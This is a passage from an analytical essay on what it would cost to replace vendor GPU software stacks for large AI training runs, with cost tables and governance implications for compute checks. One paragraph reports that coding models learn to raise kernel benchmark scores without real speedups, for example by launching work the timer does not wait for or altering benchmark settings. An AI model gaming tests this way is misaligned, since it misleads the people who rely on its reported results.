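V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose sub-networks sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to be sent between GPUs, and on an H800 this communication can delay the arithmetic. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once for each of them, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPU inside. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors to manage this traffic, and wrote parts of the code for those processors in PTX to control exactly what they did. This left about 15% of each GPU's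 processors doing no model arithmetic, which the engineers judged worthwhile because the other processors no longer had to wait.

PTX is part of CUDA, and DeepSeek's PTX code still went through Nvidia's assembler, userspace driver, kernel driver and firmware. News reports in January 2025 were therefore wrong to describe DeepSeek's use of PTX as bypassing CUDA. The company replaced library code, and did so again when it wrote its own matrix library for V4.

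DeepSeek kept the vendor's driver despite strong reasons to replace it. It was short of GPUs, its access to new ones depended on US export rules, and its engineers could clearly work at a low level. The training run lasted about two months, and DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state. A new driver would have put that stability at risk, and drivers account for little of the time in a large training step.

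### Google's and Huawei's stacks belong to other vendors

Google routinely trains at scale without Nvidia's software. In v6.1, 8,192 Ironwood TPUs, Google's own AI chips, reached the target quality in 1.70 minutes, and the system kept 96% efficiency up to 4,096 chips. Because Google designs the TPU and writes its compiler, driver and firmware, its engineers don't have to guess how an instruction is encoded or wait for another company's header files.

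Huawei is in the same position with CANN, its software for its Ascend chips. Cheng and colleagues list CANN among the software stacks for alternatives to Nvidia, along with those of Cambricon and Moore Threads, which also supply the software for their own hardware. A developer who moves from CUDA to CANN depends on Huawei instead of Nvidia, and Huawei can put a limit in any layer, including signed firmware.

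These stacks show that a company with full knowledge of a chip and a great deal of money can build software for very large runs. They are weak evidence that outsiders could do the same, because outsiders lack the documentation and the signing key. A government that fears dependence on Nvidia could also buy or build chips together with their software, as China has done.

### What a slower stack costs

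If an independent stack got 60% of the vendor software's throughput on the same GPU, matching 10,000 GPUs on the vendor stack would take 10,000 / 0.6, or about 16,700. The 60% figure is plausible for a stack without specially tuned kernels, since the slowest of Yang and colleagues' bit-exact Triton kernels fell below it in their comparison with cuBLAS. The table uses $40,000 for each GPU with its share of the server and network, a round number for illustration.

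| Throughput relative to the vendor stack | GPUs needed to match 10,000 | Cost of the extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16,667 | $267 million |
| 75% | 13,333 | $133 million |
| 90% | 11,111 | $44 million |

At about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, again with its share of the server and cooling, the 60% stack also draws 10 extra megawatts.

These cost estimates are probably too low, because GPUs in larger clusters spend more of their time exchanging data. When CoreWeave doubled its cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs, training time fell from 3.09 to 2.02 minutes, a speedup of only 1.53 times. At that rate, replacing the lost throughput would take about 23,000 GPUs. The real number should lie between 16,700 and 23,000, because the benchmark trains a model of fixed size and slower arithmetic leaves the network more time to exchange data. More GPUs also means more failures, so a job on 16,700 GPUs would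 stop about two thirds more often than one on 10,000.

The vendors keep improving too. Hardwareluxx reports that between v6.0 and v6.1 AMD gained about 20% through software alone, and Nvidia between 20 and 85%, depending on the model. If the vendor gains 20% and the independent stack does not improve, it drops from 60% of the vendor's speed to 50%, and the run needs 20,000 GPUs instead of 16,700.

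Engineers could close much of the gap, but it is unclear how many it would take. The Apple GPU driver took two principal developers about two years, which would have cost about $2 million at an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year. ZLUDA's two full-time developers were still struggling with PyTorch when their funding ended. Each of these small teams built one part of a stack for one GPU at a time.

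A stack for long runs in a data centre needs a driver, tuned kernels, communication between servers, monitoring, and people on call when a job stops at night. Vendors employ whole teams for small parts of this work. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) has nine authors and covers only AMD's benchmark entries. If building the stack took 100 engineers three years, it would cost $150 million. Raising throughput from 60 to 90% would save $222 million at 10,000 GPUs, more than covering that cost. At 1,000 GPUs it would save only $22 million, and the project would lose about $128 million.

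That calculation compares one independent stack with a better one. The vendor's software comes with the GPU at little or no extra charge, and its performance counts as 100% by definition. A company that can use it has no financial reason to pay for a full replacement, which probably explains why DeepSeek and others replace only the libraries. A complete independent stack makes sense only for someone who can't use the vendor's, or who wants control for its own sake and is willing to pay for it.

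### Whether AI-written code changes the cost

Coding models are already reducing the engineering work. Hardwareluxx attributes part of the software gains in v6.1 to coding agents, which now monitor training runs and adapt GPU kernels. An independent project can use the same agents. Kernels suit them well because a kernel runs in milliseconds, and a program can compare its output with PyTorch's and measure whether it got faster.

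Kernels still need careful checking, because in a two-month run a fast kernel with a rare fault is worse than a slow one. Cheng and colleagues found that their model at first got almost no correct answers on several basic families of operations, especially variants of convolution, and needed special training data to improve. They also warn that models learn to get better scores without writing faster kernels, for example by launching work that the timer doesn't wait for or by changing the benchmark's settings.

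Drivers are a harder case, because their worst faults are rare and depend on the hardware. Both AI-assisted GPU drivers of 2026 worked surprisingly soon, but Elangovan's relied on amdgpu for the difficult parts, and nvdriver, which passed its tests on eight V100s, crashed on some other cards. A fault that stops each GPU once a year on average would probably never appear in a test on eight GPUs, but on 16,700 it would stop the job 46 times a day. Finding such a fault takes weeks of running thousands of GPUs, even if a model can write the fix quickly.

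AI-written code therefore seems likely to help most with throughput, which is what the 60% in the example measures. It also helps the vendors, who have the fleets to test on. It is unclear how much it can shorten the work on reliability, because coding models are improving quickly and nobody has yet tried them on an independent driver across a large cluster.

### What scale means for governance

These numbers are somewhat reassuring for a government that puts checks in the vendor's software. Anyone who replaced the stack to avoid the checks would need thousands of extra GPUs, bought or smuggled, a building with enough power for them, and rare engineers who could make the new stack work without the vendor's help. Any of these could attract attention. A cloud provider required to run Fleet Intelligence would also have to explain why so many of its GPUs had stopped reporting. The extra cost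 is probably prohibitive for a smuggling ring or a start-up. tinygrad can already manage a small run on one server, but most of these checks are not meant to catch runs that small.

A determined government, however, could pay the roughly $670 million that the example's 16,667 GPUs would cost. The cluster's size might not reveal it either, since it would be about 3% as large as SpaceX's existing Colossus 2 data centre, which Hardwareluxx puts at 550,000 accelerators. A state that can wait also doesn't need to match the vendor's speed. It can use the same 10,000 GPUs and let a two-month run take a little over three months.

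Writing an independent stack is seldom a state's easiest option, which weakens the worry about states. A state that has the GPUs can keep an old copy of the vendor's software offline, or modify Nvidia's published kernel modules and keep everything else. China can also train on Huawei's chips. A state would need a full replacement only if the vendor built a limit into its closed userspace software for a new GPU generation, because there would be no older version to fall back on. Even then, a limit in the signed firmware would still apply, so a government worried about well-funded states gains more from a check in the firmware than in any layer above it.
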